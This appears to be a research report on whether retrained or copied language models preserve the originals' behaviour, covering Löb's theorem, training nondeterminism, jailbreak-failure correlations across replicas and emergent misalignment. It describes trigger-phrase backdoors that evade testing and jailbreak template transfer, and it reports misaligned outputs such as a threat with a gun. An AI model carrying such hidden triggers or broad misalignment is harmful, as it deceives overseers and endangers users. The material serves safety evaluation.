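A copy that matches the original on each of two tested requests may still differ from it when the requests are combined. Suppose the original and the copy each refuse request X with probability 0.98 and request Y with probability 0.98. If the replies are independent, each system refuses both requests with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that Justifiable Trustworthiness extends to combined requests when the replies are independent. But when a user makes both requests in one conversation, the first reply can influence the second. The probability of two refusals could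 then be anywhere from 0.96 to 0.98, and it could differ between the two systems.

### Why tests can refute equivalence but not establish it

Glukhov (2026) argues in *Position* that testers can't get around these limits for trained models by running more tests, because no finite set of tests is enough to prove two models equivalent. Suppose two models agree on every input in a finite test set. For any input *x* outside the set, some function matches the first model on all the tests but differs from it at *x*. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, so the second model could be computing that one. But a single input on which the models differ is enough to show that they aren't equivalent. For chat models, this means a difference in the probabilities of replies, not just in a single pair of replies.

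Angius and Primiero make the same point about ordinary software: two programs that behave identically during a finite period of observation may still be different. Glukhov thinks the problem is worse for trained models because their developers never wrote a full specification to test them against.

The problem is most serious when someone wants to hide a difference. An attacker could train a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token phrases. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about 10³⁰ years to try them all.

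Glukhov's claim that equivalence is undetermined, and not merely difficult to verify, is slightly too strong for models that accept only inputs up to a fixed length. Such models have a finite number of possible inputs, so testing all of them would in principle show whether two models are equivalent, although nobody could do it.

Glukhov accepts that two models often don't need to be fully equivalent in practice if they perform equally well at their job, but he makes an exception where a hidden difference could do serious harm. He asks anyone who claims that two models are the same to specify which inputs the claim covers and how much difference they would tolerate. Random testing can support a more modest claim of this kind, such as a limit on how often the models disagree on inputs like those tested.

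Two models with identical weights compute the same function, but models with different weights may do so too. In a simple network, an engineer can swap two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, without changing any output. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

### When a reasoner judges its own copies

A cautious AI system might want to prove that a copy of itself is safe before launching it, because a proof can cover every possible input. But if the copy relies on the same proof system as its maker, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to such a proof.

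Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express claims about its own proofs. Write □φ for the claim "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts T would accept it for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only when T also proves φ. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, the formula amounts to "T does not prove that 0 = 1". A consistent system can't prove this about itself, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

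The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences guarantees that one exists. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The next steps can be carried out inside T. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, because the proof of ψ can be checked in T. From ψ and □ψ, T proves φ. So □ψ implies □φ, which implies φ by the assumption. T therefore proves that □ψ implies φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

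Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, apply the theorem to an agent that builds successors like itself, as a floor repeats one tile. The agent, A, has a goal G and takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. It considers building a copy, B, with the same goal, the same rule and the same proof system. The obstacle arises in four steps:

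1. Under its own rule, A must prove in T that building B leads to G.
2. A reads B's program and proves that B will take an action *b* only if T proves the sentence φ_b, "if B does *b*, then G".
3. A doesn't know which actions B will choose, because B will face situations that A can't foresee. So for every action *b* that B might take, A needs to get from "T proves φ_b" to φ_b itself. In other words, it needs T to prove □φ_b → φ_b.
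4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves φ_b.

A therefore has to separately verify each action that B might take, which defeats the purpose of leaving the decisions to B. A can easily prove that B has the same program and will reason as A would, but it can't prove in general that this reasoning leads to true conclusions.

The result limits what A can prove about B, but B may still be safe. Someone using a stronger proof system may be able to prove that T's conclusions are true and that B will therefore reach the goal. The theorem also assumes an idealised agent that acts only on proofs, unlike today's chat models.

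### Weaker successors and probable trust

One reply is for each agent to build a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ has the same axioms plus, for each sentence φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the corresponding axioms for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust the proofs of a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the axioms "if T₉₉ proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since each system's added axioms cover only proofs in the system below it.

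This solution gives up exact copying, because no agent in the line can approve a successor that uses the same proof system. The line also has to end. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors, but the last one uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Later agents can prove less than earlier ones, so they may reject good actions that earlier agents would have approved.

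Another reply replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps revising them as it computes. The probabilities serve as prices in a betting market, and the algorithm sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

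Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm comes to trust its own later judgments. If it assumes that in a year it will give a sentence a probability above 90%, then under that assumption it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90% today. It doesn't need a proof that its later self will be right, so it avoids the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

Self-referring sentences make the word "about" necessary. An example is "next year, the algorithm will give this sentence a probability of at most 90%". If the later probability is above 90%, the sentence is false, so the algorithm should not trust its later self in that case. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by blurring the cut-off, so that a probability just above 90% counts only partly as above it.

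This reply gives up certainty. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, with no general limit on how long the algorithm must run before its self-trust becomes reliable, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theorem covers the later beliefs of one continuing process, not those of a copy that receives different information. It also applies only to beliefs, so a copy could agree with its original about every mathematical sentence and use that knowledge to pursue different goals.

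## Why training twice from one setup gives different models

None of these proofs helps a laboratory that has lost a model's weights and must train it again from the old code, data and seed. Retraining usually produces different weights, because processors round numbers in ways that vary from run to run and training magnifies the differences. The new model may also behave differently, because many patterns of behaviour fit the same training data.

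### How rounding changes a sum

A computer stores most numbers to a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition. One that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Processors that train neural networks typically keep about seven digits or fewer, so their errors are smaller, but the order of additions still affects the result.

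Each training step involves a huge number of such sums. Graphics processors, the chips that do most of this work, split a long sum into parts, process them at the same time and may combine the results in whatever order they arrive, which depends on tiny differences in timing. Using more or fewer chips also changes how the numbers are grouped.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, examined this effect in cuDNN, a library of routines that many training programs use. In one test, the output of a single operation varied by 0.003%. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because the variation doesn't come from a random-number generator. Engineers can make cuDNN repeat its calculations exactly, but this slows it by about 15%, which matters to auditors who want to reproduce a training run.

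### How training magnifies a small difference

Each training step uses the current weights to calculate an adjustment to them. If one weight differs slightly between two runs, the adjustments differ slightly too, and the next step starts from weights that differ in many places.

Summers and Dinneen trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 models, varying that source and holding the others fixed. In another 100 runs, they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent.

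| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagreed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit had almost the same effect as replacing all the starting weights. Such a change could turn a weight of −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only by such a change, one model had an accuracy of 41% after three passes through the training images and the other had 31%, but both finished at about 90%.

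Despite their equal scores, the two models often make different mistakes. Each gets about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and they disagree on about 1,060. At least one must be wrong wherever they disagree, so up to about half of each model's mistakes are ones the other doesn't make. The pattern also held for a small language model and for a larger image classifier, where pairs of models disagreed on about 21% of images. On the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, the one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together.

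Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when in training a network is most sensitive to small changes in its weights. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen point, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies with the same data order and no other random differences, so only that change could make the copies differ.

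To compare the finished models, they mixed their weights. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the error on the training data, the barrier between the models is the largest value of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for any α between 0 and 1. A barrier near zero means that every mixture works about as well as the two models themselves. A high barrier means that some mixtures work much worse, which suggests that the models have found separate solutions.

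Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change 0.5% of the way through had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training reduced this sensitivity but didn't eliminate it.

Reordering a network's units changes its weights without changing its outputs, so a barrier between two models doesn't prove that they behave differently. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering that would line the two models up. The best one they found did not lower the barrier, and the models' internal activations differed too. They concluded that the models had probably learned different functions, though a better search might find a match.

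Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity fades early when they made one change and then kept everything else the same. Summers and Dinneen instead trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let a source of randomness vary for the rest of training. The final accuracies differed almost as much as when it varied from the start. A same-seed rerun on ordinary hardware is closer to this second case, since rounding can differ at every step. Getting the first few minutes of training exactly right would therefore not be enough to recover the original model.

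### A same-seed rerun of a language model

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained Pythia-160M, an openly available language model with 160 million weights. They used the original seed, data order and code version, but 8 graphics processors instead of 32.

To test how alike two models were, the researchers trained one to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained the other on those numbers. The second model often picked up the preference, especially if both had started as the same model. Among runs with a clear effect, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points for identical models, but only 6 points for models with the same starting weights and a different data order. The preference transferred between the original Pythia-160M and its rerun only about as well as it did between models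 with different data orders.

By this measure, repeating the seed preserved little more than the starting weights. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because using fewer chips grouped the additions differently, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

They also trained the model with a newer version of the code, and this run departed much more from the usual pattern. They later found that the two versions shrink the weight adjustments on different schedules, so the adjustments in the newer run totaled about 6% more. A laboratory that updates its software before a rerun could change its training setup this way without noticing.

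Siblings should usually stay closer together than replicas trained from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found that networks are far less sensitive to small changes after pretraining than at a random start. Longer pretraining doesn't always help, though. When they took versions of the language model BERT from three points in its pretraining and trained each on five tasks, the version with the most pretraining was the most sensitive on two of the tasks. Another language model, OLMo, also became more sensitive with longer pretraining when they trained it on mathematics problems.

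### Many functions fit the same data

Very simple models can end up with the same behaviour despite small differences in training. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a single-layer network, none of its answers to the test images changed. Training such a network is like rolling a ball into a bowl, where it settles at the same lowest point wherever it starts. Adding a second layer made the results vary.

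Larger networks have many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose every harmful request in a model's post-training data is in English and is answered with a refusal. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" both fit the data perfectly. Two training runs could produce models that follow different rules, and no test in English would tell them apart.

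In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training setup underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. They looked for differences among such models with stress tests, which use inputs for which the training data did not determine the models' behavior. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier 50 times with different random seeds. The models' scores were almost the same on ordinary photographs but varied far more on pixelated ones. The scores of models that screened retinal photographs for eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data.

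McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) reported an even wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained one pretrained BERT model 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so in this report's terms the 100 models are siblings. Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples like those in its training data. But on pairs in which the subject and object swap places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the sentences share the same words will answer that it does.

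Someone who tested just one of the 100 models could have predicted any other model's score on familiar examples to within about a point, but would have learned very little about how another model handles swapped sentences. Adding more familiar examples to the test would not have helped, because the shortcut works well on them.

### Newer evidence from language models

BERT is a small model from 2018, and McCoy and colleagues repeated only its later training. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining itself by analysing 50 runs of the Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run at a given size used a different seed, which set both the starting weights and how the training text was divided and ordered.

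Average scores were largely stable across seeds, but individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Models with different seeds reached a κ of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% and differ on the rest. Models this small often guess, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

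Two copies may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in pretraining, when the models were still poor at the tests. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models had all settled on the same wrong default answers.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size went badly wrong, with sudden jumps in training error and unusually low final scores. Statistics of their weights diverged from those of the other runs well before their scores did. The researchers also tested for gender bias, which is closer to a model's values than exam scores are. The results varied widely between seeds, but they attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

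Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) studied the later stage of training in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. Their title refers to large language models, but they tested only RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On a task of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, two models agreed only 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

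One of their most striking figures can't be right as printed. They report that pairs of models with about 90% accuracy at recognising paraphrases were both correct on only 52% of examples. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of examples must both be right on at least 80%. The figures for the other two tasks are consistent, but a study of one older model with five seeds is weak evidence of how much today's chat models vary.

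### An error in the PolyPythias models

The PolyPythias collection also includes models meant to separate the two effects of a seed. At the 160-million-parameter size, three "weight-seed" models were supposed to differ from Pythia-160M only in their starting weights, and three "data-seed" models only in their data order. Tang and colleagues report in a footnote that the released weight-seed models did not train from different starting weights.

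In the saved files, the weights at step 0 differ from those of Pythia-160M as much as independent random numbers would. At step 1, they match Pythia-160M exactly, so something had apparently reset them. To check that the finished models came from these reset weights, Tang and colleagues looked at the weights for unused vocabulary entries. Training text doesn't affect these weights, which only shrink at a steady rate. In the finished models, they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1.

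The weight-seed models were still not perfect repeats. The program that adjusts the weights keeps a running record of earlier error signals, and this record seems to have kept one signal from before the reset. The models had the same starting weights and data order as Pythia-160M, and differed only by this small disturbance in the record and ordinary numerical differences. By the end of training, they were about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed models were. The mistake therefore showed how a small early disturbance can grow during the pretraining of a language model.

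Any study that used the released weight-seed models to isolate the effect of starting weights needs to be redone. Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different starting weights for their own work. They also found that, contrary to the claim in the release, the data orders of the data-seed models do not match those of the models that vary both factors, so comparisons that rely on this match are also unsound.

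The error does not undermine the main PolyPythias results on scores, agreement and failed runs. Those results compare models that differ in both starting weights and data order, and Tang and colleagues confirmed that three of the 160-million-parameter models do have different starting weights. Because both factors vary together, the results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

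### When variation between runs is harmless

Keller Jordan (2023) argues in *Calibrated Chaos* that most of this variation is harmless on the test distribution, the whole population of inputs from which a test set is drawn. He found that standard image classifiers score differently on a particular test set but have nearly the same accuracy across the population, so a higher score is usually due to chance in which inputs were sampled.

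The figures from Summers and Dinneen fit this argument. Suppose a share *p*ⱼ of all runs gets image *j* right, and a run's success on one image is independent of its success on the others. The standard deviation of accuracy on *n* images is then

(1/*n*) × √(Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)).

If a run gets image *j* right with probability *p*ⱼ, the chance that exactly one of two runs gets it right is 2*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ). Since two models disagree on about 10.6% of images, the average of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) can be at most 5.3%. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation of accuracy is at most √(0.053/10,000), or 0.23 percentage points. The measured values were 0.21 to 0.26 points, about what we would expect from models that are equally good overall and make different mistakes.

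Jordan also proves that some variation is unavoidable if groups of trained networks are well calibrated. In a well-calibrated group, about 70% of the images that 70% of the networks label "cat" are cats. The other 30% of the networks label each of those images as something else, so the networks can't all agree.

Jordan's argument and underspecification are compatible because they concern different inputs. His main result is about new inputs of the same kind as the training data, where mistakes on different images are nearly independent and mostly cancel out in the average. But a model that relies on shared words gets nearly all the swapped sentences wrong together. If McCoy's models had made independent mistakes, their scores on even 100 swapped sentences would have had a standard deviation of no more than 5 points, which is too small to explain a range from 0% to 66%.

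A common remedy is to train several models and average their predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single models to 2.9% between groups of ten. Averaging works well for mistakes that vary from model to model, but if most of the models have learned the same shortcut, the averaged predictions will reflect it too.

If a laboratory retrains a lost model and the run doesn't fail outright, the new model's average score on familiar questions should therefore be close to the old one's. The two models may not match as closely on requests unlike those in the training data, which are the ones an attacker is likely to try. Comparing refusals across training runs that use the same seed gives more direct evidence about that risk.

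## Experiments on safety behaviour in retrained replicas

Chang and colleagues retrained small language models from scratch on the same data, repeated the same safety training, and tested whether the new models had the same weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful requests past a model's refusals. The retrained models shared many of these weaknesses but not all, and reusing the original random seed barely improved the match.

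### The models and the prompts

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, the collection has three models with 1 billion weights that differ only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models on the same data with two post-training seeds, which produced 150 models.

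They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They had already dropped any prompt that closely matched the post-training data, since a model might refuse it from memory. WildGuard, a language model that classifies other models' responses, labelled each response as a refusal or not. If a model refused a prompt 15 times out of 20, its failure rate on that prompt was 25%.

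Each model therefore had a list of 3,212 failure rates. To compare two models, Chang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between their lists. The correlation is 1 if plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the two lists have no linear relationship.

### Correcting for random word choice

A model that truly fails on a prompt half the time might fail 8 times in one set of 20 responses and 12 times in the next. To remove this noise, Chang and colleagues first measured how well each model agreed with itself. They split its responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, worked out the failure rates for each half and correlated the halves. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full set of 20 responses is

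ρ = 2*h*/(1 + *h*).

If *r* is the measured correlation between models *a* and *b*, the corrected correlation is

*r*/√(ρₐρ_b).

In a group of twelve models from one recipe, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between siblings from 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between models from different pretraining seeds from 0.767 to about 0.81. Random word choice thus explains most of the disagreement between siblings, but only a small part of the disagreement between models from different seeds.

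### Siblings, new seeds and new data

Across all 25 recipes, the corrected correlations averaged 0.984 for siblings, 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 for models with different seeds and data. Two other measures gave the same order. One compares the two models' failure rates on the tenth of prompts where the first model fails most often. The other counts near-certain failures, meaning prompts on which a model fails at least 90% of the time.

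| How the two models are related | Corrected correlation | Second model's failure rate on the first's weakest tenth, relative to the first's | Near-certain failures of one model that are also near-certain in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Same data, new pretraining seed | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Different data and pretraining seed | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

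Siblings agreed more closely than new-seed replicas in all 25 recipes, with correlations 0.145 to 0.209 higher. Changing the data as well as the seed lowered the correlation by only another 0.032 on average. So a model of this kind retrained with a new seed will resemble the original only slightly more than a model trained on different text would.

With a correlation of 0.811, one model's failure rates can still account for about two-thirds of the variation in the other's (0.811² ≈ 0.66). A prompt that works very well against the original will probably work against the replica too, so testers should start with such prompts when they test the replica.

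But much of this agreement would exist between any two models in the study, because all 150 had the same general design and post-training data, and some prompts are harder to resist than others. Chang and colleagues could estimate this effect for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, or reusable wordings. They estimated how effective each template was against each model and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracted both effects to isolate the model's particular response to each combination. On these prompts, the subtraction widened the gap in correlation between siblings and new-seed replicas from 0.210 to 0.525.

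The attack template that worked best on a model also worked best on its sibling in 67% of pairs, but on a new-seed replica in only 27%. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of siblings and 25.3% of new-seed replicas. A developer who strengthens a model against its most effective known attack may therefore miss the attack that works best on a new-seed replica.

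A model's failure rates were distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its sibling among 75 candidates by picking the one with the closest failure rates. They found the right one every time, and 98% of the time when they used just 50 randomly chosen prompts. When a model came from a run the method had not yet covered, the method picked the right data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases.

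### Repeating the original seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether keeping the original seed would preserve a model's refusals. They took one model from their main recipe and pretrained it twice more with the same seed. Each rerun's starting weights matched the original's bit for bit. They then post-trained all three models the same way, using four seeds for each.

| Relationship, main recipe | Corrected correlation |
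|---|---|
| Siblings | 0.985 |
| Same-seed reruns, compared with the original and each other | 0.844 |
| New pretraining seed | 0.814 |

The same-seed result is only about 18% of the way from the new-seed result to the sibling result, so an engineer who has lost a model's weights would restore little of its particular pattern of refusals by retraining with the old seed.

Even this small advantage is uncertain, because it rests on repeats of a single base model. The first rerun had a correlation of 0.839 with the original and an average correlation of 0.828 with the two models that had different seeds. By this measure, the advantage of sharing a seed was about 0.01, not 0.03. On harmless requests, new-seed models had the higher average correlation, at 0.851 compared with 0.819 for same-seed models.

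The training records fit the previous section's account of rounding errors. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started identical runs and found that nearly all groups of weights differed by a few parts per million after one training step. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first full rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, which differed from the original's, but they did not agree with each other detectably better than the first rerun agreed with the original.

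Chang and colleagues also trained one model with the original's starting weights and another seed's data order, and a second with the original's data order and the other seed's starting weights. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only their data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

The result was very different when Chang and colleagues repeated only the post-training. They post-trained twelve combinations of base model and seed a second time, changing only how they divided the work among processors, and the corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999. A laboratory that loses its finished chat model but still has the base model could therefore recover almost exactly the same pattern of refusals, at least for models of this size.

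A retrained replica would have to start from the right base model, and average scores may not reveal a mistake. Chang and colleagues ran into this when they tried to reproduce a small chat model from Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, using the starting weights named in Ai2's documentation. Their version's refusal rate was within 3 points of the original's on each of seven sets of prompts, but the uncorrected correlation between the two models was only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of their own versions. When they examined the weights, they found that Ai2 had started from a different file in the same repository. Starting from that file raised the correlation to 0.949.

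### How often a model fails

Data affects how often a model fails more than it affects which prompts the model fails on. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise because there were only 25 recipes, and the 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

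These results are compatible with the correlations because a correlation does not depend on the overall failure rate. Suppose one model fails on three prompts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and another at 20%, 40% and 60%. The correlation is 1, although the second model's failure rate is 10 percentage points higher on every prompt. A data recipe that makes a model less cautious in general could have this effect.

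The peculiarities of a single training run probably make some prompts more effective and others less so, and these changes partly cancel when averaged over thousands of prompts. Keller Jordan's calculation for image classifiers relies on the same kind of cancelling. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The cancelling is far from complete, since the pretraining run still explains about a third of the variation. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the opposite order to the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. One replica therefore gives only a rough estimate of even the average failure rate of its training setup, and testing several gives a better one.

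### Errors by the judge and other limits

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as failures. In an audit of responses from the 150 models, it labelled 55% as failures, while two human annotators labelled 30%. It missed very few real failures, but nearly half of its failure labels were wrong. The study's absolute failure rates are therefore much too high unless corrected.

WildGuard's errors could also have exaggerated how well siblings agree, because siblings tend to write almost the same responses and WildGuard may make the same mistake about both. To check this, the two annotators labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for siblings than for models from different pretraining seeds. By WildGuard's labels for the same responses, it was 0.203 higher. The 95% interval for the human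 figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

The largest models had 1 billion weights, far fewer than leading chat models. The gap between siblings and new-seed replicas was similar in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and it remained when Chang and colleagues used different safety data. Neither result shows whether the gap would persist in a much larger model. Repeating the study at that scale would be expensive because it would require several complete pretraining runs on the same data.

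Refusals are also only a small part of what people mean by a model's values. Two models might refuse the same requests but differ in whether they would deceive a user, or they might both generally avoid causing harm but recognise different disguised requests as harmful. The correlation of 0.844 measures how well one learned behaviour reproduces under attack, not the share of a model's values that survives retraining.

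### Seeds in later training

Most developers who adapt a model start from someone else's finished weights, so their versions share a pretraining run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how much the random seed matters in this case. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 harmful requests that a model fulfilled.

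The further training raised this score substantially in every case, but the seed affected how far it rose. The spread was widest among five versions of Llama trained for four passes through the same data, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82.

Some of this range comes from random word choice. If each of 440 responses had the same 78% chance of being harmful, the scores from five tests of a single model would typically spread over about 4 or 5 points. Fraser and colleagues also picked the widest range among many combinations of model, data and training length. Differences between seeds remained when they removed the random word choice, so the seed does have an effect. But 9 points is probably an overestimate.

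Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the seed for the last stage of post-training. Across three seeds, refusal rates differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the prompt set, but the corrected correlations stayed between 0.981 and 0.989. In their models, a new seed late in training could noticeably change how often a model failed while leaving its weak points mostly the same.

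The content of the training data had a larger effect in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions led to a much lower harmfulness score than training it on the human-written answers. The human-written answers therefore did more damage than the process of further training itself.

### Differences that appear only after more training

Two models can also seem equally safe at one stage and diverge at the next, as two versions did in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They differed in only 500 million tokens of text, about 1% of their pretraining. One version received web text, and the other received safety material that included descriptions of harmful requests with criticism of unsafe answers. After identical training on example answers, the two versions scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions.

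The researchers then trained both versions for helpfulness, not safety, on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.0. When they instead trained the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate again fell more for the web version (16.9 points) than for the safety version (6.1).

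The order of the data mattered as well as its content. The researchers gave two more versions the same safety material and web text in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by about 21 points on average when the safety material came last and about 36 points when it came first. An engineer who rebuilds a training setup with the right documents in the wrong order could therefore produce a model that passes the early tests but later loses more of its refusals.

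The effect may be small in models with much longer pretraining. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to a model already trained on about 4 trillion, the safety version's advantage shrank to about half a point. The safety version also refused harmless requests more often, and an automatic classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' responses were, so the advantage is not purely an improvement in safety.

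### Seeds and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The questions did not ask for anything harmful, so this is closer to a change in values than a lower refusal rate would be.

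Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment. One unfinished sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure-code version of one model wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about threatening the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a case as emergent misalignment if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse than the secure-code version.

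Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard with both seeds. Three met it with only one seed, and seven met it with neither. (The last number is six in the paper's text but seven in its results table.) A developer who trained one of the three models only once could have found either that it met the standard or that it didn't, depending on the seed.

The seeds differ less in their underlying scores than in their verdicts. In all three inconsistent models, the insecure-code version scored worse with both seeds, but the difference was statistically significant with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the differences were 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale. Two seeds per model are enough to show that the verdict sometimes changes, but too few to estimate how often.

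The seed also affected how well early stopping worked as a remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that had learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, that version came after 24 of 40 training steps with one seed and after 12 with the other. The model had learned 97% of the task by that point in the first run, but only 75% in the second. Stopping the second run at step 24, as in the first, would have produced a misaligned model.

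Truthfulness depended on the seed in a similar way. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B learned 93% of the coding task before its score on a test of common falsehoods got worse. With the other, the score fell before the model had learned any of the task, so stopping training early could not teach the task without lowering the score.

Results were more uniform when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. All 12 became significantly misaligned by the same measure. The advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm and safety, which probably explains part of the difference. Results may also vary less between runs when the training data pushes strongly in one direction, and the seed may matter most when the effect is close to the threshold.

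In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other causes of variation. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how large the weight adjustments are at each point in training. They looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned in general, but found no clear example. Apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so some of the variation in smaller studies may be measurement noise. They did not compare seeds, so their result doesn't rule out the differences that Schreiber and Goldstein found.

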